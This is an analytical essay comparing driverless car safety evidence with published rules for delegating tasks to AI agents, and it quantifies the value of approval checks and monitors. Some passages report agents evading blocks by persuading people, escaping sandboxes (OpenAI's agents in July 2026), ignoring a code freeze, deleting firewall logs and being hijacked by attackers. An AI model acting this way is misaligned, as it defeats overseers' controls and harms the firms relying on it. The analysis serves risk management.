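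Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, but this matters less than one might expect. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving the latest cars. The insurer Swiss Re did the analysis with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent. Alcohol plays a part in about 41% of fatal crashes. If the same were true of serious injuries, excluding alcohol-related crashes would cut the expected number from 58 to about 34, compared with Waymo's three.

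About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes IIHS studied were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. That makes the injury figures look better than they would if every car had carried a passenger, though pedestrians presumably benefit just as much when an empty car avoids them.

### What the averages leave out

Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argues that fewer crashes per mile are necessary but not enough. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that driverless cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. Few people would call this a success. He therefore wants cars to meet several requirements, such as obeying road rules and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Koopman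 and Widen (2024) made a similar case in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*.

So far Waymo hasn't shifted risk in this way. Its crashes that injure pedestrians are down 93%, and those that injure cyclists are down 86%. But it has what Koopman calls risk hot spots, or dangerous mistakes with a common cause. In June 2026 nearly 4,000 Waymo cars were under recall because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A city's average crash rate could look excellent even if road workers faced a new danger.

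A hot spot is a good reason to stop driverless cars from doing something specific, such as using ramps near roadworks, until the company has fixed the fault, but not to keep them off the road altogether if they are much safer everywhere else.

### What a year's delay would cost in the Bay Area

If a regulator had taken Waymo's cars off Bay Area roads for a year, they would have driven about 61 million fewer miles, based on their recent pace. Their total mileage there rose from 67.1 million in Waymo's March 2026 figures to 82.4 million in its June figures.

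The number of injury crashes the regulator would accept depends on the baseline and on what people would do without robotaxis. Some would drive or take an ordinary taxi, but others would take a bus or stay home. Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. The table therefore shows the result if every robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving, and if only half do.

| Baseline for human drivers | Every mile replaces human driving | Half the miles do |
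|---|---|---|
| Waymo's | 370 more injury crashes | 165 more |
| IIHS's | 60 more | 20 more |

On Waymo's figures, about 11 to 23 of the extra crashes would cause a serious injury or death. The IIHS row is uncertain because it relies on only about five Waymo injury crashes in San Francisco. All four estimates assume the cars stay as safe as they have been.

The estimates vary widely, but delay leads to more injuries in every cell. Delay would be harmless only if most robotaxi miles added to traffic instead of replacing human driving. With Waymo's baseline, the cars reduce injuries as long as at least a tenth of their miles replace human driving. With IIHS's baseline, the threshold is about a quarter.

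These numbers are for a fleet of the present size. If a pause also held back the fleet's growth, the loss would be greater, because there would be fewer robotaxis in each later year. It would then be closer to a year of benefits from the larger future fleet, and the best-known estimate of the loss from waiting is about this effect.

### RAND's case against waiting for perfection

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND, a US research institute, modelled what would happen if regulators allowed driverless cars that were only slightly safer than people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two futures:

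1. Cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and by 2060 they account for 80% of all miles. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives.
2. Regulators insist on near perfection, so the cars arrive only in 2040. People then adopt them faster, and they reach 80% of miles in 30 years. By 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives.

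Kalra and Groves ran 500 such scenarios. Introducing driverless cars early saved more lives than waiting in most of the scenarios over the short term, and in all of them over the long term.

Cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers save few lives directly. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If cars that are 10% safer drove a tenth of all miles, they would save about 370 lives a year, whereas cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of miles would save nearly 27,000. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports the same pattern in RAND's results, in which an earlier launch prevents thousands of deaths over the first 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. An early launch is therefore valuable mostly because it leads to much safer cars sooner.

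This assumes that driverless cars improve because people use them, not just because time passes or engineers test them privately. It also assumes that the strict rule delays the launch by a long time (20 years in RAND's example). With a delay of only two years, the difference would be far smaller. Finally, it assumes that ordinary cars don't become so safe in the meantime that driverless cars would add little safety. Kalra and Groves (2017) say in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model doesn't predict how fast driverless cars will spread or improve. Users supply those numbers, and the model calculates the deaths.

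The public must also tolerate the early crashes. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. She thought the right threshold for allowing the cars on the road was probably between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was running a driverless car start-up at the time and said he had no influence on the work.

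Waymo's history fits only part of the model. Its cars were already far more than 10% safer than human drivers after 7 million miles, a tiny distance by national standards, so regulators never had to choose between mediocre cars now and good ones decades later. This weakens the argument for releasing barely adequate systems so that they can learn. Holding back a system that is already much safer than people becomes harder to justify, however, because more people die during the delay and there is less improvement to wait for.

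### How many clean miles are enough

A rule that allows driverless cars once they are 10% safer depends on measuring their safety. Test driving can show a 10% improvement for common crashes, but deaths are so rare that showing the same improvement for them requires driving an enormous distance.

The calculation is short. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprising stroke of luck, so one can rule out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The highest failure rate still in play is the one for which

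(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The earlier figure of 3,000 false alarms for an AI authorized to launch nuclear weapons comes from the same rule.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this to cars by treating each mile as a trial. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and none could have a fatal crash. Injuries were about 70 times as common, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

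Even 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If their death rate were close to the human one, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, and that still wouldn't be precise enough to confirm a 10% improvement. One of RAND's two studies recommends considering a launch when the cars are slightly safer than people, but the other shows that nobody could verify this for deaths before the launch.

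Waymo reported no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. By the 3/*n* rule, its true rate could still have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national death rate. Waymo has since driven almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but it doesn't publish deaths as a separate category because it considers the distance too short for a meaningful comparison. RAND's figure also assumes no fatal crashes, and after one the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

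The rule also assumes that all miles are alike. A clean record in dry Phoenix is weak evidence of safety in snow, and a software update may introduce a fault that earlier miles could not have exposed. The problem was not new in 2016. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Ladkin (2025) complains that Kalra and Paddock didn't mention aerospace researchers who had reached similar limits nearly 25 years earlier.

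Regulators have to use data on more common harms to estimate the risk of death. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious injuries makes it likely that its cars also kill fewer people, since serious injuries and deaths both tend to come from fast, violent crashes. But this inference depends on the two having similar causes, so it would fail for a fault that rarely causes crashes but usually kills someone when it does.

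### Cruise after October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows how the backlash Kalra feared can happen. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then began pulling over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits that month, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024. Uber's earlier programme had collapsed after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018 despite having a backup driver.

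The suspension didn't need to depend on a crash rate. One crash is very weak evidence about that rate, and a human driver caused this one, but it revealed a specific fault in the car, which could move off without detecting a person under it. Regulators also rely on companies to report what their cars do, so when they can't trust a company, they lose the main evidence that its cars are safe.

Outsiders could not easily have defended Cruise with statistics either. Teoh and colleagues found 41 Cruise crashes in driverless operation that might have merited a police report, 38 of them in 2023, but left Cruise out of their comparison with human drivers because it didn't publish suitable mileage figures. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether 41 crashes is a good record or a terrible one. Waymo publishes its mileage, which gives it some protection if one of its cars has a crash as shocking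 as Cruise's.

San Francisco probably lost little from the withdrawal, because Waymo kept operating there and drove 13.5 million driverless miles in the area in 2024. California withheld autonomy from a company that had a known fault and had given an untrustworthy account of it, and let Waymo, which had neither problem, continue. The city would have lost much more if the state had banned all robotaxis.

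### What carries over to software agents

A firm deciding whether an agent should deploy its software or grant access to its systems also needs to know how often people make mistakes in the same work. Police write reports on car crashes, but nobody keeps a public record of mistakes such as deleting the wrong database, so the firm will rarely find a figure. Even for driving, two careful estimates of how often people crash in San Francisco differed by a factor of five. A firm would do better to count its own staff's errors for a few months before the agent takes over than to rely on an industry average.

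It also needs to count exposure, which for cars means miles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) illustrates this with reports of driverless car incidents. The number of incidents per month rose very slightly over time, while the number per million miles seemed to fall, though neither trend was statistically significant. The comparison is rough, since the incidents came from several places and the miles only from California. Lists of agent accidents, such as the 290 reports of damaged files, include no count of exposure, so they show what can go wrong but not whether agents do it more often than people. Agent developers already log what their agents do, so they could publish the missing figures, as Waymo does for its cars.

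Miles driven are also more alike than an agent's actions. An agent might read 10,000 files safely and then delete a customer's account, so a count of all its actions would make it look safer than it is. The firm should separately count the times the agent had a chance to do serious damage.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a car, for two reasons. First, attackers study agents for ways to make them fail, as they did with Claude Code's auto mode, and the 3/*n* rule can't account for them. Few drivers study Waymo's software for a way to make it crash. Second, agents can change faster. Waymo pools results from many versions of its software and tests each new version before release, but an agent may get an entirely new model after a month. The firm should then restart its count of clean trials, or at least give the old ones much less weight.

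The limits Waymo placed on its cars apply better to AI agents. During the period IIHS studied, the cars didn't carry passengers without a driver on freeways, where 22% of human drivers' crashes happened. They operated only in chosen cities without much snow, and a car in an unusual situation could request information from a remote person. Waymo's record is therefore evidence for giving a system a great deal of autonomy within a small action space and enlarging that space gradually, rather than for giving an agent access to everything a firm owns because it has done one job well.

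In some fields, people can get much of the benefit of AI without letting it make the decision. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 on a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. Radiologists made the final decision throughout, so a hospital could have had these gains without letting AI diagnose patients by itself.

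## Government advice and published rules on delegation

Waymo chose which roads its cars could use, and the Swedish hospitals left the final decision to radiologists. Any organisation that deploys an AI agent has to set similar limits. Since 2023, AI developers, governments, safety researchers and an oil company have published voluntary advice on how to set them. Suppose a firm wants an agent to summarise its meetings, pay its suppliers' invoices and change which systems each employee can use. Nearly all the advice would allow the agent to summarise meetings, but the advice conflicts on the other two tasks.

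### OpenAI's test of suitability

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) proposes seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable. The first is that whoever deploys or uses an agent should check that it can do the task reliably in the conditions it will meet. Long tasks are harder to do reliably because small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time.

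Shavit and colleagues suggest testing each part of a task separately, starting with high-risk actions such as payments. An agent can do every part well and still combine them badly, so they also recommend testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use. An invoice agent, for example, should face duplicate invoices, changed bank details and suppliers that don't exist before it handles real money.

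The paper argues that some decisions may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. For example, it says the user should authorise a large, irreversible payment. It says developers should block other actions entirely, such as controlling weapons. It gives no rule for choosing between requiring approval and blocking an action, and it leaves open whether some actions, such as forming contracts, should always need approval.

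The paper anticipated two ways an agent could get around a block. It might persuade a person to take the forbidden action, for example by emailing an administrator to change access rights that it can't change itself. It might also escape its sandbox. The paper doubted that existing sandboxes could contain highly capable agents, and in July 2026 sandboxing failed to contain OpenAI's own agents. The paper acknowledges that none of its seven practices covers attackers who hijack an agent, which is a serious gap for an agent that reads invoices from strangers.

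### The six agencies' limit

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published much stricter advice in May 2026. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

They also suggest reducing or eliminating low-value processes where possible instead of automating them. This goes further than withholding a task from an agent, because nobody has to do the task at all. A firm that receives forty small invoices a month from one stationery supplier could ask for a single monthly invoice, leaving fewer payments for a person or an agent to get wrong.

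The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want system designers or operators, not the agent itself, to decide when an agent must ask for approval. This makes sense because an agent that misjudges an action will often misjudge whether the action needs approval. Agents also shouldn't be able to change their own privileges or move from low-risk to riskier work on their own. The firm would have to be careful about letting an agent manage access rights, since an agent that can edit everyone's access can edit its own unless the software prevents it.

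One of their scenarios resembles the invoice task. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. With the agent's privileges, the attacker can alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

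In another scenario, an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. The agencies recommend two controls that would help. One holds any request to delete logs until a person approves it, and the other runs agents where they have no write access to logs. The second is better for an agent that only installs updates, because it doesn't need that access.

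### Singapore's factors

Singapore's regulator, IMDA, asks organisations in version 1.5 of its framework to weigh an agent's benefits against its risks. The framework lists factors that affect how bad a failure would be and how likely it is, but has no restriction equivalent to the agencies' "only".

Impact depends on how much error the work can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, exposure to outside content, and use of a vendor's agent that the organisation can't fully inspect. IMDA contrasts an agent that summarises internal meetings with one that carries out financial transactions, where an error would do more damage. IMDA gives no weights or cut-off, so two firms could score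 the same agent differently.

IMDA also notes that fixed workflows suit some uses better than agents. Invoice payment is a good candidate. Conventional software can compare each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, pay it if all three match, and send it to a person if they don't. An agent might help investigate mismatches, but it wouldn't need the power to pay.

If the firm does use an agent, IMDA prefers limits that the surrounding system enforces to instructions in a prompt. For example, the firm would remove a tool or make it read-only instead of telling the agent not to use it. An agent can ignore instructions, as happened with Lemkin's code freeze. IMDA also advises that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. If a sales manager can't give anyone access to the payroll system, an agent working for that manager couldn't either.

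IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) applies the framework to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. By default, OpenClaw can open any file that the person who installed it can open. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 security flaws related to it, over ten of them critical. IMDA advises against using the standard version in core production systems or with sensitive data, and tells individuals to avoid it for financial transactions. It suggests replacing a single agent with broad access with several narrow ones, such as one for the calendar and another for coding.

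IMDA considers approval necessary before OpenClaw makes payments, deletes critical data, runs code in production or writes to outsiders on an organisation's behalf. The system should enforce this, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an approval rule in its prompt. IMDA also recommends testing the rule, for instance by asking the agent to clean up a folder and checking that it stops before deleting anything. It acknowledges that a personal assistant needs broad access to be helpful, but wants people to accept the risk deliberately rather than because they left the default settings unchanged.

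### Apollo Research's three levers

Many methods for judging an AI system's danger start with what the model can do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety firm Apollo Research, think this approach isn't ready for policymakers who want to prevent a loss of control over AI. Researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, and at what level they become dangerous. A firm that buys access to a model knows even less about these questions, but it knows where it plans to use the model and which systems it will connect the model to.

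They therefore propose restricting three things that the deploying organisation controls:

1. The deployment context is the combination of a use and a setting. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is far less risky than one that helps the same army select targets.
2. Affordances are the resources through which a system can affect the world, such as an email account or internet access.
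3. Permissions determine what the system may do with those resources. An agent with access to a social media site might have permission to read posts but not to publish them.

Their example is an email assistant that starts with an inbox, a calendar, the internet and the user's files. They remove internet access, which answering emails doesn't require, and the permission to delete messages, since archiving clears the inbox just as well. They then consider limiting the assistant to one folder of files and letting it see only whether the user is busy, not the details of appointments. The assistant can still do nearly everything the user wanted. The example leaves out prompt injection, though most of these restrictions would also limit what a hijacked assistant could do.

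Asking whether an agent needs a dangerous power is less useful when its task is to use that power. An agent that changes access rights needs permission to change them, so the firm has to decide whether to use an agent for this task at all. Stix and colleagues treat critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes settings. They would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the work, recommends being prepared to forgo some deployments.

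The approach still requires some judgement about capability. Anyone using the checklist has to assess what behaviour each permission would unlock given the system's capabilities, and whether the system could manipulate people into granting it more permissions. Stix and colleagues expected that much more advanced systems might eventually get around such limits, as OpenAI's agents soon did, and that commercial pressure would weaken the limits anyway. They are still right that an organisation can restrict an agent today without waiting for researchers to agree on what the model can do, but it has to test whether the restrictions hold each time it adopts a stronger model.

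### Allowed Autonomy Levels

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, keep capability in the assessment but use it only as a ceiling. They work at ExxonMobil and compare an agent to an employee who is able to do a job alone but still needs a manager's permission. A reviewer first rates the agent's capability from C1 to C5, then assigns an Allowed Autonomy Level no higher than that rating:

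- **A1:** A person calls the agent for one bounded task and corrects any error.
- **A2:** The agent advises, and people take all the actions.
- **A3:** The agent acts under supervision. Its actions need approval, or must be reversible or have some other means of limiting the damage.
- **A4:** People set the goal and constraints but don't supervise each step, even though some actions may be irreversible.
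- **A5:** People set policies, and the agent runs operations within them without routine human involvement.

The level also can't exceed the accountability the organisation is prepared to accept. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the organisation should redesign the application before deploying it.

ExxonMobil runs two systems one autonomy level below what they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could operate at A4, but ExxonMobil keeps it at A3 and has a supervisor approve consequential actions because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It could operate at A3 but only gives advice, because a mistake could endanger people and installing the wrong equipment in a well is hard to undo.

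Zheng and colleagues believe these deployments show that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no error rates and no comparison with other ways of assigning autonomy. They also rely on engineers to catch bad advice from the second system, though they acknowledge that its outputs can't be checked against an external source of truth. Limiting a system to advice is still safer than letting it act in that setting, but by less than they imply.

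Tying autonomy to accountability has the practical advantage that someone has to agree to answer for the agent before it starts work. But willingness to accept accountability is a poor measure of safety. A reckless company might accept it for almost anything, and the customers whose data leaks don't get a say. Accepting accountability also means little if the harm is larger than the company could ever pay for.

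### Three tasks under five sets of rules

The advice mentions only some of the firm's three tasks directly, so several entries in this table are interpretations.

| Source | Summarising meetings | Paying invoices | Changing access rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit and colleagues | Yes, if the agent is reliable enough | The user authorises large payments | Not covered, but high-stakes changes would probably need approval |
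| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Yes, if the meetings aren't sensitive | No, if "only" means only | No, and the agent must never change its own rights |
| IMDA | Yes | Yes, with enforced limits and a person's approval, though a fixed workflow may be better | Depends on the system, with approval for high-stakes changes |
| Stix and colleagues | Yes, with access to the transcripts and little else | The agent prepares payments, and whether it can release them depends on the setting | Depends on the setting, and probably not in critical infrastructure |
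| Zheng and colleagues | A1, when someone asks for a summary | Probably A3, with approval | A2 or A3, depending on the firm's risk questionnaire |

A firm that followed the agencies strictly would withhold two of the three tasks, while one that followed IMDA might withhold none. Much of the disagreement is over whether to judge a task's risk before or after adding safeguards. Paying invoices sounds risky in general, but less so if the agent can pay only approved suppliers, at most $500 per invoice and $5,000 a month, and the bank enforces these limits. The firm then knows the most it could lose in a month, and could probably recover much of any loss from suppliers it already deals with.

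IMDA considers the risk that remains after such limits and leaves each organisation to decide whether it is tolerable. The agencies don't make clear whether they mean the risk before or after safeguards. A firm that judged risk before safeguards would have to rule out some tasks it could make quite safe. But if it judged the risk afterwards, it could justify almost any task by adding an approval step, even if its staff would approve nearly every request. A reasonable compromise is to count limits like the bank's fully and approval steps much less.

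Sources also differ on who sets the approval rules. The agencies assign this to designers or operators. IMDA would let users add their own boundaries, such as requiring approval for purchases above a chosen amount. In its example from the Chinese company Tencent, users can relax a coding agent's default settings for low-risk projects. Claude Code's auto mode is harder to classify because Anthropic designed the rules, but a second AI model decides which actions to block. The agencies may have meant only to forbid an agent from deciding for itself when to ask for approval, in which case a separate checker would be acceptable.

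### The words that decide the answer

Each set of rules depends on a term it doesn't define. The agencies never define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", IMDA doesn't define "tolerable", and Zheng and colleagues leave "acceptable" to a company's existing questionnaires. OpenAI was the most candid about this, and listed what counts as "sufficient" evaluation among its unanswered questions.

Even for the easiest of the three tasks, summarising meetings, the risk depends on the meeting. A weekly sales meeting is low-risk, but a meeting about which employees to dismiss involves very sensitive data, although the agent does the same work with the same tools. IMDA's factors would distinguish the two cases, because they count sensitive data separately from the consequences of an error. A firm applying the agencies' rule might approve "meeting summaries" as a category and miss the difference. It would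 do better to approve the agent only for named meetings.

Some vagueness is unavoidable in advice for hospitals, banks and small shops, because a loss of $5,000 might be trivial for a bank and ruinous for a shop. But the advice could have included more worked examples near the boundary, as Apollo Research did with the email assistant, or recommended that each organisation write down its own threshold before it assesses an agent. Without a threshold, the manager who wants the agent can decide afterwards that the risk was low.

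### Agents already do sensitive work

The agencies' limit doesn't match how organisations use agents. The agencies write in their introduction that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and CISA, the US cyber security agency among the six, repeated the point about mission-critical settings when it announced the advice. The National Security Agency, another of the six, is part of the Pentagon, whose leaders have ordered faster adoption of AI.

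IMDA's case studies include two companies that would struggle to meet the limit. One is Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which records the agent may use and caps the expenses it may approve and the money it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential. Salaries and bank details stay inside the hardware, so the agent can't leak them. The agent could presumably still approve a false expense claim below the cap, but the design prevents the worst outcomes without relying on the agent's judgement.

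At Bank of Singapore, part of the OCBC banking group, agents read customers' tax filings and property documents and draft a memo on where their wealth came from. Staff check the work and make every decision. The agents have almost no power to act, but the data is highly sensitive, so the agencies' rule seems to exclude this use. A ban would deprive the bank of a useful drafting tool, when it could also prevent a leak by giving the agents no way to send data out. Both accounts come from the companies themselves and include no error rates, so they show that such designs exist but don't establish that they are safe.

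The agencies may not have intended a permanent ban. They conclude by advising organisations to deploy agents incrementally, beginning with low-risk tasks, and much of their document concerns controls for high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any. MeriTalk's *CISA Offers Guide for Careful Agentic AI Adoption* also interpreted the advice as a recommendation to start in low-risk settings before expanding to more critical ones. On that reading, the agencies' position is much closer to IMDA's, and organisations could deploy the invoice agent at a later stage.

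The milder reading fits the document as a whole better, but the strict one is a sensible default for a firm that can't enforce limits outside the model or doesn't know which systems its agent can reach. The agencies want caution to continue until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, but like Dayos, they give no threshold for when that has happened. A firm that follows this advice by not letting an agent pay invoices on its own therefore has to decide what evidence would justify reconsidering. Otherwise, it may keep the restriction long after it stops being useful, or drop it as soon as the accounts department falls behind.

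## How to decide which tasks to withhold from an agent

To settle in advance what evidence would justify giving an agent a power, a firm has to compare what the power is worth with the harm it could do. For the agent that might delete records from the customer database, a short inequality makes the comparison. The firm should grant the power only if

*B* > *p*(1 − *c*)*L* + *K*

Here *B* is the extra benefit per run of letting the agent delete records instead of using the best alternative, such as a fixed script or an employee. In each run, the agent attempts a harmful deletion with probability *p*, and a control stops a share *c* (the catch rate) of those attempts. Each attempt that gets through costs *L*, and the control costs *K* per run.

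### A worked example

Suppose the agent attempts a harmful deletion once in 10,000 runs, each successful deletion costs $1 million, and controls are free. The catch rates below come from Anthropic's tests of approval prompts and auto mode in Claude Code.

| Control | Catch rate | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $100 |
| A person approves each action | 13.6% | $86.40 |
| Automatic check, tested on real overeager actions | 83% | $17 |
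| Automatic check, tested on planted dangerous commands | 89% | $11 |

If the power is worth $20 a run, the firm should grant it with the automatic check but withhold it if a person's approval is the only control. Granting it breaks even at a catch rate of 80%, nearly six times the rate Anthropic's testers achieved.

The 83% figure is probably more relevant for a database clean-up, because an agent that deletes too much is usually being overeager. But Anthropic's sample was small, and the true expected loss could be anywhere from about $9 to $30 a run, so the firm can't be confident it is below $20.

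A weak control can cost more than it saves. Suppose the firm uses the 89% check and adds an employee who spends eight minutes reviewing each run. At $75 an hour, that costs $10 per run. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed. At that rate, the employee would cut the expected loss from $11 to about $10.40 and bring the total cost to $20.40, which is more than the power is worth.

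Reducing the loss from a bad run is often easier than catching more bad runs. If "delete" only hides a record for thirty days, a bad run might cost $50,000 instead of $1 million. At one bad run in 10,000, the expected loss would then be $5 a run, even with no check on the agent.

### When nobody knows how often the agent fails

The firm rarely knows *p*, but it can work out how small *p* needs to be. With a benefit of $20 and a catch rate of 89%, the agent must attempt a harmful deletion in fewer than one run in 5,500. By the 3/*n* rule used for driverless cars, about 16,500 clean runs would show this with 95% confidence. In general, the firm needs

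*n* = 3(1 − *c*)*L* / (*B* − *K*)

A run is clean here only if the agent attempts nothing harmful. Attempts that the check blocked still count against the agent, so the firm has to review them as well as any accidents.

The firm can collect these runs without letting the agent delete anything, by having it propose deletions and comparing them with employees' decisions. At 50 runs a day, collecting 16,500 would take eleven months. The test is also strict, because an agent that attempts harm once in 10,000 runs is good enough in this example, yet has about an 81% chance of at least one harmful attempt in 16,500 runs. After one such attempt, the firm would need about 26,000 runs in total.

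The number of clean runs needed falls in proportion to the possible loss. With the loss capped at $50,000, the firm needs 825 clean runs, or less than three weeks' work. It could therefore start the agent on records it can easily restore and add others as clean runs accumulate.

Changing the model undermines the count. *Book Review* (Piccard, 2011), which reviews the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* for a university course, gives an example from nuclear power. When the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened in 1979, the industry had 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 came from reactors as large as the one that failed. If both records had been clean, 500 reactor-years would have ruled out an accident rate above 0.6% a year, while 35 would have ruled out only rates above about 9%. A firm whose supplier replaces the model halfway through the eleven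 months has a similar problem.

Attackers make *p* harder to estimate, because it then depends on who is trying. For an agent that reads strangers' messages, *p* could jump in the week after someone publishes a working attack. The firm can instead assume that one attack a year will succeed. If the agent does 1,000 runs a month, a $1 million loss averages about $83 a run, and the firm should withhold the power. If the loss is capped at $50,000, the average is about $4 a run, and the firm can grant the power.

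The 13.6% and 89% catch rates are for shell commands, so they may not hold for deletions in a customer database. A firm can measure its own rate by planting harmful requests among the real ones and making sure that none of the planted ones runs. If a control caught 27 out of 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%, which isn't precise enough when the break-even point is 80%. Catching 90 out of 100 would be enough, since the range would then start at about 82%. The planted requests should include expensive mistakes, because a control that stops many cheap ones and misses a million-dollar one can still have a high catch rate.

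A firm that skips these tests will probably guess, and the guess will depend on whom it asks. Piccard cites the physicist Richard Feynman's account of the Space Shuttle, in which managers put the chance of losing a flight at about one in 100,000 and engineers put it at about one in 100 or 200. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. In the database example, a guess of one in 100,000 would justify granting the power with no control. A guess of one in 100 would mean an expected loss of $1,100 a run, even with the 89% check.

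### What it costs to withhold a power

A firm that withholds a task from an agent loses the staff time the agent would have saved. This loss is the easiest to count, and often the only one people consider.

Whoever does the task instead of the agent will also make mistakes. Suppose the agent saves $15 of an employee's time per run, and employees make a million-dollar mistake once in 200,000 runs. Avoiding that mistake is worth $5 a run, which brings the agent's total benefit to the $20 in the example. If the agent's expected loss were $17 a run, leaving out the $5 would lead to withholding a task worth delegating.

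Employees who can't get an approved agent may use their own. If one in 50 withheld runs is done by an agent on an employee's personal account, where there are no controls, the expected loss is $100 for that run, or $2 averaged over all withheld runs. But that agent can delete records only because the employee can, so it is better to remove the delete right from employees who don't need it than to give it to the approved agent as well.

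A firm also learns less about an agent it doesn't let act. The agent's drafts show how often its decisions are bad, but not how it behaves after its own actions have changed the data, or whether staff notice when something goes wrong.

Finally, slow defence can be expensive when attackers use automated tools. Suppose a security agent could disconnect an employee's laptop whenever it suspects an intruder, but is right only 1% of the time. Each false alarm costs $200 in lost work, and each real intruder does $50,000 more damage if the laptop stays connected for another hour while a person investigates. Disconnecting at once prevents an average of $500 of damage per alert and costs an average of $198 in lost work. The firm should therefore let the agent disconnect laptops despite the false alarms, because someone can reconnect them. The same numbers wouldn't justify letting it wipe laptops,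 which is harder to undo.

That example may understate the value of automatic action, because a person who investigates an alert doesn't always act on it, as OpenAI found in June.

### Anthropic's argument for deploying more

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that not deploying agents means giving up more as they become more capable. A year earlier, the company would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By May 2026 such access was routine, and Anthropic said it had made its developers more productive. The company argued that once an agent can do work that used to take a person or a whole team, the balance strongly favours using it, provided that developers can make the product safe.

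The argument is right that a more capable agent brings more benefit, but the possible loss also grows, as Anthropic acknowledges. If a stronger agent is worth $200 a run instead of $20, and could do $10 million of damage instead of $1 million, the result of the inequality doesn't change. Capability favours deployment only if the benefit grows faster than the expected loss. Anthropic's answer is to cap the damage. For example, a firm can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data.

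Anthropic also profits when other companies deploy its agents. If an agent wrongly deletes data, the firm with the database bears most of the loss and its customers bear some, but Anthropic gets paid for the run either way. Charles Perrow objected to risk assessments that ignore this kind of difference. According to *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a set of online reading notes, he distinguished risks that people accept, such as skiing, from risks imposed by profit-making firms that could reduce them.

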